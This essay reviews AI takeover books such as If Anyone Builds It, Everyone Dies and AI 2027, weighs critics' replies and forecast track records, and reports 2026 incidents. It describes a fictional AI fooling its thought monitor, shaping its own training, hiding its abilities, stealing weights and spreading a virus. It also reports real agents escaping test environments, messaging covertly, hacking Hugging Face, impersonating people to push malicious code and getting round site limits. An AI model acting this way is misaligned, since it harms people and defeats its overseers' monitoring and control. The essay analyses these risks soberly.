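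Galvanic leaves Sable working on hard mathematical problems overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI. The passages that AI in Context reproduces in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give the figures. Sable thinks a hundred vectors a second on each chip for sixteen hours, and the authors put the total at over 1 trillion. Sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds, so the sum is

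100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 trillion

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that if each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think all of Sable's vectors. That figure is correct for one trillion vectors, but 1.152 trillion would take about 16,400 years.

Each of the 200,000 chips produces 5.76 million vectors in the night, which the same person could think in 30 days. Two hundred thousand people with a month each could do a great deal of mathematics, but not everything that one person could do in 16,400 years, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. The story relies on the parallel scaling law to get round this limit. The book compares Sable to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", and much of what follows depends on that sharing being nearly perfect.

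Galvanic's engineers have trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen tricks that worked on earlier models, and a smaller AI monitors it for forbidden thoughts. But overnight Sable thinks so much about how to think that it ends up using different concepts, as a physicist's account of lightning differs from a story about an angry god. The alarm doesn't go off because it was built to catch thoughts expressed in the old concepts. Sable can now plan to improve itself and escape its makers.

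Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day on the answers it gives. Gradient descent strengthens thinking that seems to have contributed to a right answer, and it can also strengthen thoughts that contributed nothing. So while Sable solves a few of the problems, it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants its future versions to have. The next day's training reinforces those thoughts along with the reasoning that solved the problems.

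Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". Bostrom had imagined an AI that set out to prove the same conjecture, and had also warned that an AI might fail its harder tests on purpose.

Kraus, reviewing the book in December 2025, called the Riemann hypothesis arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Bensinger wrote in September 2025 that the book based Sable's night of sudden progress on the big jump OpenAI's o3 had made on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Bensinger added that the Riemann hypothesis looked like a good candidate for the next jump of that size.

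The episode requires Sable to be skilled at mathematics, outwit its makers, and keep quiet. A system could be superb at mathematics without being able to seize power, so even an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence for the rest of the story. A published proof also can't settle whether an AI somewhere is hiding a different ability, because a successfully hidden ability would leave no results to publish.

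### The cold and the cancers

Galvanic never planned to release the full Sable, so it sells a weaker version. Hundreds of companies adopt it with little scrutiny. The copies that people watch least closely find one another and begin to plot. Some steal Sable's weights from Galvanic. Others steal cryptocurrency and rent enough computing power to run a large copy that nobody monitors. That copy takes charge of the rest. Their human helpers include people who think Sable is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. Intelligence agencies notice the hacking and blame a human gang. Up to this point, the plot is close to Ord's.

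Sable also controls which model succeeds it. Galvanic plans to distil Sable, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. Copies of Sable break in and replace the distilled model with weights they have chosen. Meanwhile, Sable secretly sabotages Galvanic's rivals so that no competing AI appears.

Sable then shows more restraint than the machines in the earlier books. It doesn't kill everybody, because it still needs people to keep the power running and repair the data centres. Čapek's robots discovered a similar dependence too late. Sable also doesn't turn itself into a superintelligence, because it can't be sure that a more intelligent successor would share its aims. It takes this alignment problem more seriously than Galvanic does. In the meantime, it experiments with versions of itself that excel in one narrow field, such as biomedicine, and are too limited to disobey.

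Sable next releases a virus that causes a very mild or even unnoticeable cold. A month later, the people who caught it develop, on average, twelve different kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, humanity gives Sable enormous computing power to look for them and uses barely supervised AI across the economy to replace the lost labour. Sable's cures help, but the virus keeps mutating, so people keep needing new ones. Society just about copes by handing more and more of its work to AI.

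Sable eventually has enough computing power to solve its own alignment problem and becomes a superintelligence. It invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes to take over more of the universe. It no longer needs people. It may kill the remaining ones directly, or they may die as its waste heat boils the oceans.

Barrat's story ends with the same self-copying machines and waste heat, but Barrat's AI needs the machines to win, whereas Sable builds them after it has won. Max Harms of MIRI stresses this in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025), and adds that nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until Sable controls the planet. A reader who doubts both self-copying machines and an intelligence explosion can therefore still believe in the takeover, but only if they believe in the virus. In a comment on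 Harms's post, Collier wrote that the biologists she had asked about virus designs of this kind were extremely sceptical that anyone could get one to work without many slow real-world experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the story of Sable as one of many possible examples. They write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed.

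### What the video version left out

AI in Context, a video project of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute film and published a list of its changes. Some changes shortened the story. Others replaced abilities that, according to the list, the most powerful models of the time lacked but could plausibly gain within a few years.

| Sable in the book | Sable in the video | Reason for the change |
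|---|---|---|
| One mind across 200,000 chips | Many separate copies | Simplicity and realism |
| Reasons in vectors | Reasons in words and pieces of words | Simplicity and realism |
| Thinks over a trillion vectors in a night | Thinks less | Realism |
| Steers its next training session by what it thinks about | Retrains its own weights | Simplicity and realism |
| Could prove the Riemann hypothesis | Omitted | Simplicity and realism |
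| Has a human-like long-term memory | Omitted | Simplicity |

AI in Context made these changes to show that a dangerous AI might need only more capable versions of what companies already had. The changes also make Sable easier to catch, because its separate copies have to send one another messages that someone might intercept, and a monitor can read reasoning in words. In the book, much of Sable's secrecy depends on fictional technology.

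80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page that accompanies the video, lists evidence from real systems, such as models that resist being shut down, for some elements of the story. It also lists criticism, including the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

### The reviews and the replies

Alexander called the book impressive and would recommend it to ordinary people as an introduction, but he didn't like the story. He objected most to the parallel scaling law, which he called a deus ex machina. Most people who worry about AI expect many competing systems to improve over several years. The scaling law instead gives the story one AI that becomes dangerous in one night, which is what MIRI expects. He argued that the authors should defend such a discovery at length if they think it likely, and that otherwise they have set up the story to get the result they wanted. He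 also found the hacking and the boyfriends unnecessary, since companies now connect their AIs to the internet anyway. He preferred the duller plot of *AI 2027*, a scenario he had worked on, in which people gradually give an AI control of the economy because it makes commercial sense.

Bensinger answered that a jump like o3's is ordinary in the field. Harms likened the scaling law to real breakthroughs, such as the discovery that models do better when they reason step by step. Both said the book's argument doesn't depend on it.

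Collier complained more broadly that the book leaves premises unexplained. It devotes whole chapters to what a superintelligence would want, but only two sentences of the introduction to why AI might leap from below human level to far above it. She thought the conclusion depended on that leap, but Yudkowsky told her, after reading a draft, that it didn't. She also noticed that the book treats "grown, not crafted" as a reason to expect alien values, although Yudkowsky already expected them in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. Reaching the same conclusion from opposite evidence invites suspicion, but Yudkowsky may have had separate arguments for the two cases. Harms says Yudkowsky never thought that writing an AI by hand would make it easy to give it the right values.

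The argument over speed matters because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left. Collier replied that if progress is gradual, engineers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance. Bensinger answered by comparing the AI to a general who receives one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, testing the general's loyalty while he is too weak for a coup won't reliably show what he will do once he can stage one.

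This is a strong reply to the view that slow progress is enough to make AI safe. But whether the general's coup succeeds also depends on how many soldiers everyone else has. Collier made a similar point in her comment on Harms's post, where she conceded that she had overstated the role of an intelligence explosion in the book. She argued that an AI could be far better than human experts and still fail to take over the world, depending on how people and other AI systems respond. She still thought that Sable's sudden awakening required a sharp break with earlier systems. Another commenter disputed her account of the awakening, arguing that earlier versions of Sable had similar thoughts but couldn't act on them.

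Kraus found the human response in the story implausible. Nobody at Galvanic does any real safety testing on a system that can solve the greatest problem in mathematics, no country has meaningful AI laws, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. He also pointed out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past. They could tighten security at AI companies and biological laboratories, for instance, or have cheap models read everything a powerful one writes.

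Piper objected to two assumptions that the book hardly defends. The first is that nobody can build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals. The second is that waiting for more warning signs is pointless. She couldn't show that either was false, but concluded that the book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states".

MacAskill was harsher, calling the book disappointing in the opening of his review, which CPAML quotes. He objected to the evolution analogy, the assumption of a sudden leap, and what he saw as a confusion between misalignment and catastrophic misalignment. He argued that existing AI systems are imperfectly aligned but haven't tried to kill anyone. Bensinger replied that more powerful systems will have options nobody trained them for, and that an AI might behave well enough to keep its customers but still choose badly when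 it can do almost anything.

Part of the disagreement between Bensinger and MacAskill was a misunderstanding. Bensinger thought MacAskill was telling governments not to act, which MacAskill denied. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent and wants people to try many remedies at once, including ways of slowing AI down. He rejects the claim that only a worldwide halt could make any difference.

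*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide and make it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The signatories would bomb a rogue state's data centres if necessary, even if that state threatened nuclear war. Collier reported that mainstream safety groups think such a policy would wreck the world economy. Harms answered that eight of those chips cost over $200,000, so most people would never notice the limit, and they could keep the AI they already have. MacAskill thought a ban extremely unlikely and feared that talk of one would distract from easier measures. He described a potential donor who took the danger seriously but refused to fund safety work because the donor had come to think it meant stopping AI altogether.

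Several of these critics would support strong measures anyway. Piper thinks it is outrageous that companies are trying to build a superintelligence. Bensinger argued that on MacAskill's own view the chance of ruin must be at least 10 per cent, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds. MacAskill replied that the book makes a much stronger claim than a 10 per cent risk. Collier made the same complaint by inventing a title she could have agreed with: "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

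The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, called the first two parts the best explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, though the book didn't persuade him of its thesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* judged the title probably true. Transformer's *Book Review* found the writing smug and wanted a better explanation of why humans keep monkeys around if intelligent beings clear away whatever is in their way. The book also drew praise from former officials, including the retired general Jack Shanahan. In an endorsement that Soares lists in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Shanahan doubts that AI will lead to extinction but still wants precautions.

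Reviewing the book in the *Guardian*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He didn't think this settled whether Yudkowsky was right about AI, since a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

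## How soon the authors said it would come, and how the dates have fared

Yudkowsky and Soares count the timing of superintelligence among their "hard calls" and give no date that readers could check. Most of the other authors give some kind of date, but for different events and with very different levels of confidence.

| Author and year | Date | What would have happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | A machine passes for a person in conversation (the Turing test) |
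| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | The singularity |
| Barrat, 2013 | 2030 for about two-fifths of the people he polled, 2050 for about two-thirds | AGI |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 2022 (10% chance), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%), from surveys | A machine does most jobs as well as a typical person |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Around mid-century, from polls of researchers | AGI |
| Russell, 2019 | About 80 years away | Superintelligent AI |
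| Ord, 2020 | 50% chance within a century | Something more intelligent than humanity |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | None | Superintelligence |
| Wright, 2026 | 10 to 20 years away | The great change he describes |

Kurzweil makes the boldest prediction, giving specific years for advances in machine intelligence. He derived the dates by assuming that the price of computing would keep falling exponentially. He calculated that by 2045, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He kept his dates in a 2024 sequel.

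Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Ord make the weaker claim that nobody can rule out an early arrival, which is enough to justify a warning. If learning to control a superintelligence would take 20 years, and there is a 10 per cent chance of one arriving sooner, then anybody who puts off the work until the danger looks likely accepts at least a 10 per cent chance of being unprepared.

Ord's weaker claim is also much harder to refute than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil will have been wrong if 2029 ends and no machine can pass for a person in a long, probing conversation. No single year could prove Ord wrong, because he thought it just as likely that nothing more intelligent than humanity would arrive this century as that something would.

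### What the experts told them

Bostrom took his figures from four surveys that he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and 170 answered. Asked when human-level AI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, people at a conference on AGI gave a median of 2040, while a group of highly cited AI researchers gave 2050. The median estimates of the chance of superintelligence were 10 per cent within two years of human-level AI and 75 per cent within 30 years.

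Bostrom thought these answers gave too little probability to a late arrival. He also said that 20 years is a convenient distance for a prediction, because it is close enough to get attention but far enough off for some unknown breakthrough to happen first. He added that it may be about as long as the forecaster has left before retirement, which limits the risk to their reputation.

Neither Barrat nor Tegmark polled a representative sample. Barrat questioned people at a conference on AGI, who were presumably already interested in the subject, and Tegmark questioned researchers at meetings his institute had organised. Even so, some of Tegmark's researchers guessed that AGI was hundreds of years away.

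The 2016 survey that Ord cites, led by Katja Grace, reached a wider group of 352 researchers. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace's team asked about machines that could take over every occupation, the median was 2138. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same. The 77-year gap between the answers suggests that the researchers had no settled view.

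The forecasters did better on narrower questions. Grace also asked them about 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what AI could do about six years later. By then it could write a high-school essay but couldn't fold laundry. In its broadest summary, the magazine judged the timing of the forecasts "just right".

None of the surveys' 50 per cent dates had arrived by late 2026. Some of the 10 per cent dates had passed, including Bostrom's date of 2022, but a forecaster who gives an event a 10 per cent chance expects it not to happen. The books therefore contain very few forecasts that can be judged yet.

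### *AI 2027*: the story

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues put online in April 2025, is far more detailed. It covers events month by month and attaches numbers to many of them. Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander recalls in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo published a largely accurate five-year forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT. He expected American limits on chip exports to China about two years later than they came, and a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. OpenAI hired him in 2022, and he left in 2024 after a public quarrel.

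The scenario opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but fail at many other tasks. By the end of that year a fictional company, OpenBrain, has Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. During 2026 OpenBrain automates much of its programming, China's government brings the country's AI companies together, and junior programmers start to lose work. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-3 follows in March. It programs better than the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs many thousands of copies of it.

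By September Agent-4 does AI research far better than any person, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. In October someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China only months behind.

The scenario has two endings, which *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026) lists as "Race" and "Slowdown". In "Race" the committee carries on, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust and runs a fast-growing robot economy. By mid-2030, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* summarises it, AI has killed everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In "Slowdown" the committee shuts Agent-4 down and has engineers build models whose reasoning people can read. The result is an obedient superintelligence controlled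 by a few people, much like the Omega Team.

### The revisions

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. Its authors chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year, which is different from the year by which they thought the chance would pass 50 per cent. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent for 2026, 20 for 2027, 15 for 2028, 12 for 2029 and less for each year after. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total only passes 50 per cent in 2029. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman programmer when the scenario came out.

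In January 2026, newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their dates. According to the Irish Examiner, they now thought AI would probably program on its own in the early 2030s and expected superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said his dates had been later than 2027 from the start and were now "a bit longer still". In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become about 32, so the scenario's takeoff would begin in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

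The 65 per cent is an average of very uneven results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the authors had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would instead give a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of them were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

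Then the dates moved closer again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and raised their estimate of the pace of progress to 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

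Part of that rise may come from a change in how the predictions are scored. In August Lifland and colleagues dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had fared badly. They also made clear that their forecasts now assume AI companies go as fast as they technically can. If a government slows the companies down and the automated coder arrives late, the delay will not count against the forecast.

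### What had come true by late 2026

The table compares some of the scenario's predictions with the August review, the February grading and a wider scoring of forecasts by Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Ahead |
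| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | One index put the gap at about four months, probably too low | About right |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | It had not by August | Missed |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most in early 2026 | Missed |
| The leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against AI agents | Missed |
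| By the end of 2026, AI does programming tasks that take a person about three weeks, succeeding 80% of the time | In October, Todd thought about six hours was on track | Far behind |

The last row comes from the forecasting model behind the scenario and concerns what METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, calls a time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Three working weeks are 120 hours, 20 times Todd's six hours. The comparison is rough because companies have unreleased models and long tasks are hard to test.

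The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even METR's horizons overstate what AI can do. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI, and finds that it handles much shorter pieces of work there than on METR's tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or an extension of METR's chart would imply. Tests need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much ordinary work can't be marked this way. Naam's analysis does not cover Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

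### How other forecasters did

Todd found that over 18 months nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public did worst, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader could have done well by expecting whatever these leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18.

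AI has improved at mathematics faster than almost everyone predicted. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a great open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

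Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were too low and others too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared results with a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40 per cent, close to the actual score of 40.7. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, and Lifland and Kokotajlo note that they were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

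Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output. The surprises came mostly in revenue and on problems with checkable answers. An author who expected AI to do brilliant mathematics long before it changed most people's jobs would have been largely right about these two years.

### The pace inside the companies

An intelligence explosion would show first inside an AI company, as AI began to speed up AI research. METR looked for this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress in one.

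METR was sure that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR credited about 80 per cent of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. Staff using the strongest model estimated in informal polls that they worked 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

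Bostrom's crossover point is where an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI supplies 0.8 out of 2, or 40 per cent of current progress. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 18 and 53 per cent. It ignores any help AI was already giving in 2025 and credits the developers with everything else, including new chips. By this rough estimate, Anthropic was probably short of the crossover in October 2026, but not by much.

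Outsiders can't check the evidence closely. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic blacked out parts of the assessment, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said sharing what drove the speed-up might help others go faster. METR, which takes no payment for such work, has its own doubts, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the speed-up, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw nothing likely to halt progress within a year but had little confidence in this.

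Google found much less acceleration, and a heading in Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. The Russian news site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote over 75 per cent of DeepMind's working code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed a person's input. DeepMind's own index, built from 92 tests, had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 per cent faster, but over so few months the difference could be chance.

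Google's leaders sounded more excited than its report. The co-founder Sergey Brin said in the same week that Gemini models were already helping to make their successors. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in November the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited such self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities. The index deserves more weight because executives have products to sell, though they would also be the first to know if things had changed.

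Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's report that reality was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure is also 1.9, but it compares the growth of test scores from all causes with growth in an earlier period, so the two numbers measure different things. In August, before METR's report, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had judged that reality was behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, had published no new forecast on its blog by late November.

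The founders of DeepMind have shortened their forecasts or kept them short. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Demis Hassabis as giving about a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, while the forecasting site Metaculus reaches 50 per cent only in 2033. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, the *Free Press Journal* reported. In November Digg reported that Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 65 per cent chance before 2028. By this Legg means a system that can do the mental work an ordinary person typically can. Hassabis wants the full range of human abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. Because their definitions differ, Legg could call a system AGI years before Hassabis did, and both could be right.

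### What the dates show about the catastrophe

Fast progress weakens one common reply to the books, that AGI is too distant to worry about, and shortens the time left for safety research. But it is only weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people. The two endings of *AI 2027* share a single history until October 2027, so even if every figure for revenue and programming up to that month proved exact, that would not make the ending in which everyone dies any more or less likely than the one in which people keep control.

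Slow progress would not refute the books either, because a machine with dangerous aims would be no safer if it arrived in 2045. A long delay would damage trust in the forecasters and in any plan that depended on their dates. It could also help in a practical way, since each extra year would give engineers more time to learn from weaker systems, strengthening Collier's argument that they can.

The prediction most relevant to a takeover is how far the leader will be ahead of its rivals. Bostrom's first premise holds only if one system gets far ahead of all the others. Kokotajlo's team expected a lead of three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo later found a lead of two months at most. A lead that short could be decisive only in a very fast takeoff.

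## Escape from human control, in the stories and in real systems

An AI can't dominate anyone while its owners can still switch it off, however far ahead of its rivals it gets. A takeover story therefore needs a moment when people lose that power, and the books describe that moment in quite different ways.

| Story | Where the AI starts | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | A sealed room | It escapes; Barrat lists persuasion, threats and hidden code but doesn't choose |
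| *Superintelligence* | A sealed test environment | It talks or hacks its way out, or researchers release it because it passed their tests |
| *Life 3.0*, opening tale | A locked room | The AI stays in, and its owners take over the world |
| *Life 3.0*, another version | The same room | It manipulates a grieving employee |
| *Human Compatible* | At work, unconfined | It prevents people from switching it off |
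| *The Precipice* | A developer's computers | It gets onto the internet and hides copies of itself |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A company's chips, with a monitor | The company sells a weaker version, and copies of that steal the original |
| *AI 2027*, "Race" ending | Inside the company, doing research | A committee sees evidence against it and keeps using it |

Barrat, Bostrom and Tegmark start with a sealed machine, so the AI in their plots usually escapes because a guard makes a mistake. In most of the later stories, the AI is already doing useful work, and people lose control partly through ordinary business decisions, such as releasing a product. The later plots fit the industry better, since companies now routinely connect their AIs to the internet.

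Most of the plots follow a single system, such as the Busy Child, Bostrom's seed AI or Sable, that keeps the same aims after its escape and works towards them for as long as it takes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's alternative version, thousands of AIs would also have had to keep their aims while they waited.

In the plots, escape also tends to be a single moment that nobody can reverse. Ord's reason was the hidden copies. This assumption greatly affects the risk of a permanent escape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 100 tests and each has a 1 per cent chance of an escape. The chance of at least one escape is then 63 per cent, and if nobody can reverse an escape, that is also the chance of a permanent one. If people can reverse 99 escapes out of 100, the chance of a permanent one falls to about 1 per cent. Bostrom would object that an AI planning a treacherous turn would wait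 until it expected to win, so people could infer little about a strong system from their success in recapturing weak and careless ones.

### Yudkowsky's role-plays

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show that cutting the cables would not be enough, because an AI could persuade its keeper to release it. He invited people he had met who were sure they would never do so to play a game. The volunteer played the keeper and Yudkowsky played the AI, and they exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. Yudkowsky couldn't offer the volunteer anything of value outside the game, and the volunteer could refuse to release him for any reason or none. The first two volunteers let him out.

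Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* describes three more games against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost two and stopped playing.

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The players also volunteered, and releasing a pretend AI harms nobody. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether his arguments would work on a trained guard who had to answer to colleagues. The games do show that a person who is confident of never giving in can still do so. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, but the games don't show how much better, or whether any argument would work on everyone.

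### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI systems that escaped test environments in 2026 did so without having to persuade anyone to let them out. In July several OpenAI models reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

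OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages on a shared internal system, starting with a request for a missing file. On 26 May one of them reached the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed one route and rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the messages. The team didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing, so the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

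The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to Avcioglu (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intruder, began containing it and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and 54 days after an agent first got online. By then agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

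OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people handling the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI also had software that reads its models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later estimated that this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

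The known harm was limited. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, but it found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The company also paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Some agents refused to take part. One read the message board, called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and left. Another hesitated because nobody had asked it to attack a real company. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant one took this as authorisation and carried on. The group was divided, unlike the single-minded machine of the books, but its members still got much further together than most of them could have alone, because each could start from what the others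 had found.

### A refused request and a false police tip

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident later that month. It had given its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the most they could do. No agent broke out of the test environment, but according to AISI's *Incident Report*, some went well beyond their task of solving a security challenge on a simulated network.

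AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, then posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. This was the closest event in 2026 to Yudkowsky's game, although the maintainer was a stranger to the AI.

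AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. It found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only an alert human had prevented the attempt from succeeding.

Anthropic had meanwhile begun searching its own records. In about 141,000 test runs, it found three incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access.

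In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records there. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in the first three incidents had noticed anything before Anthropic told them. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs. That figure doesn't show that the models were cautious, because few runs put them in a similar situation. When Anthropic recreated one such situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

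The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder. Its models had taken unauthorised actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company described most of this as persistence, meaning the model worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as given.

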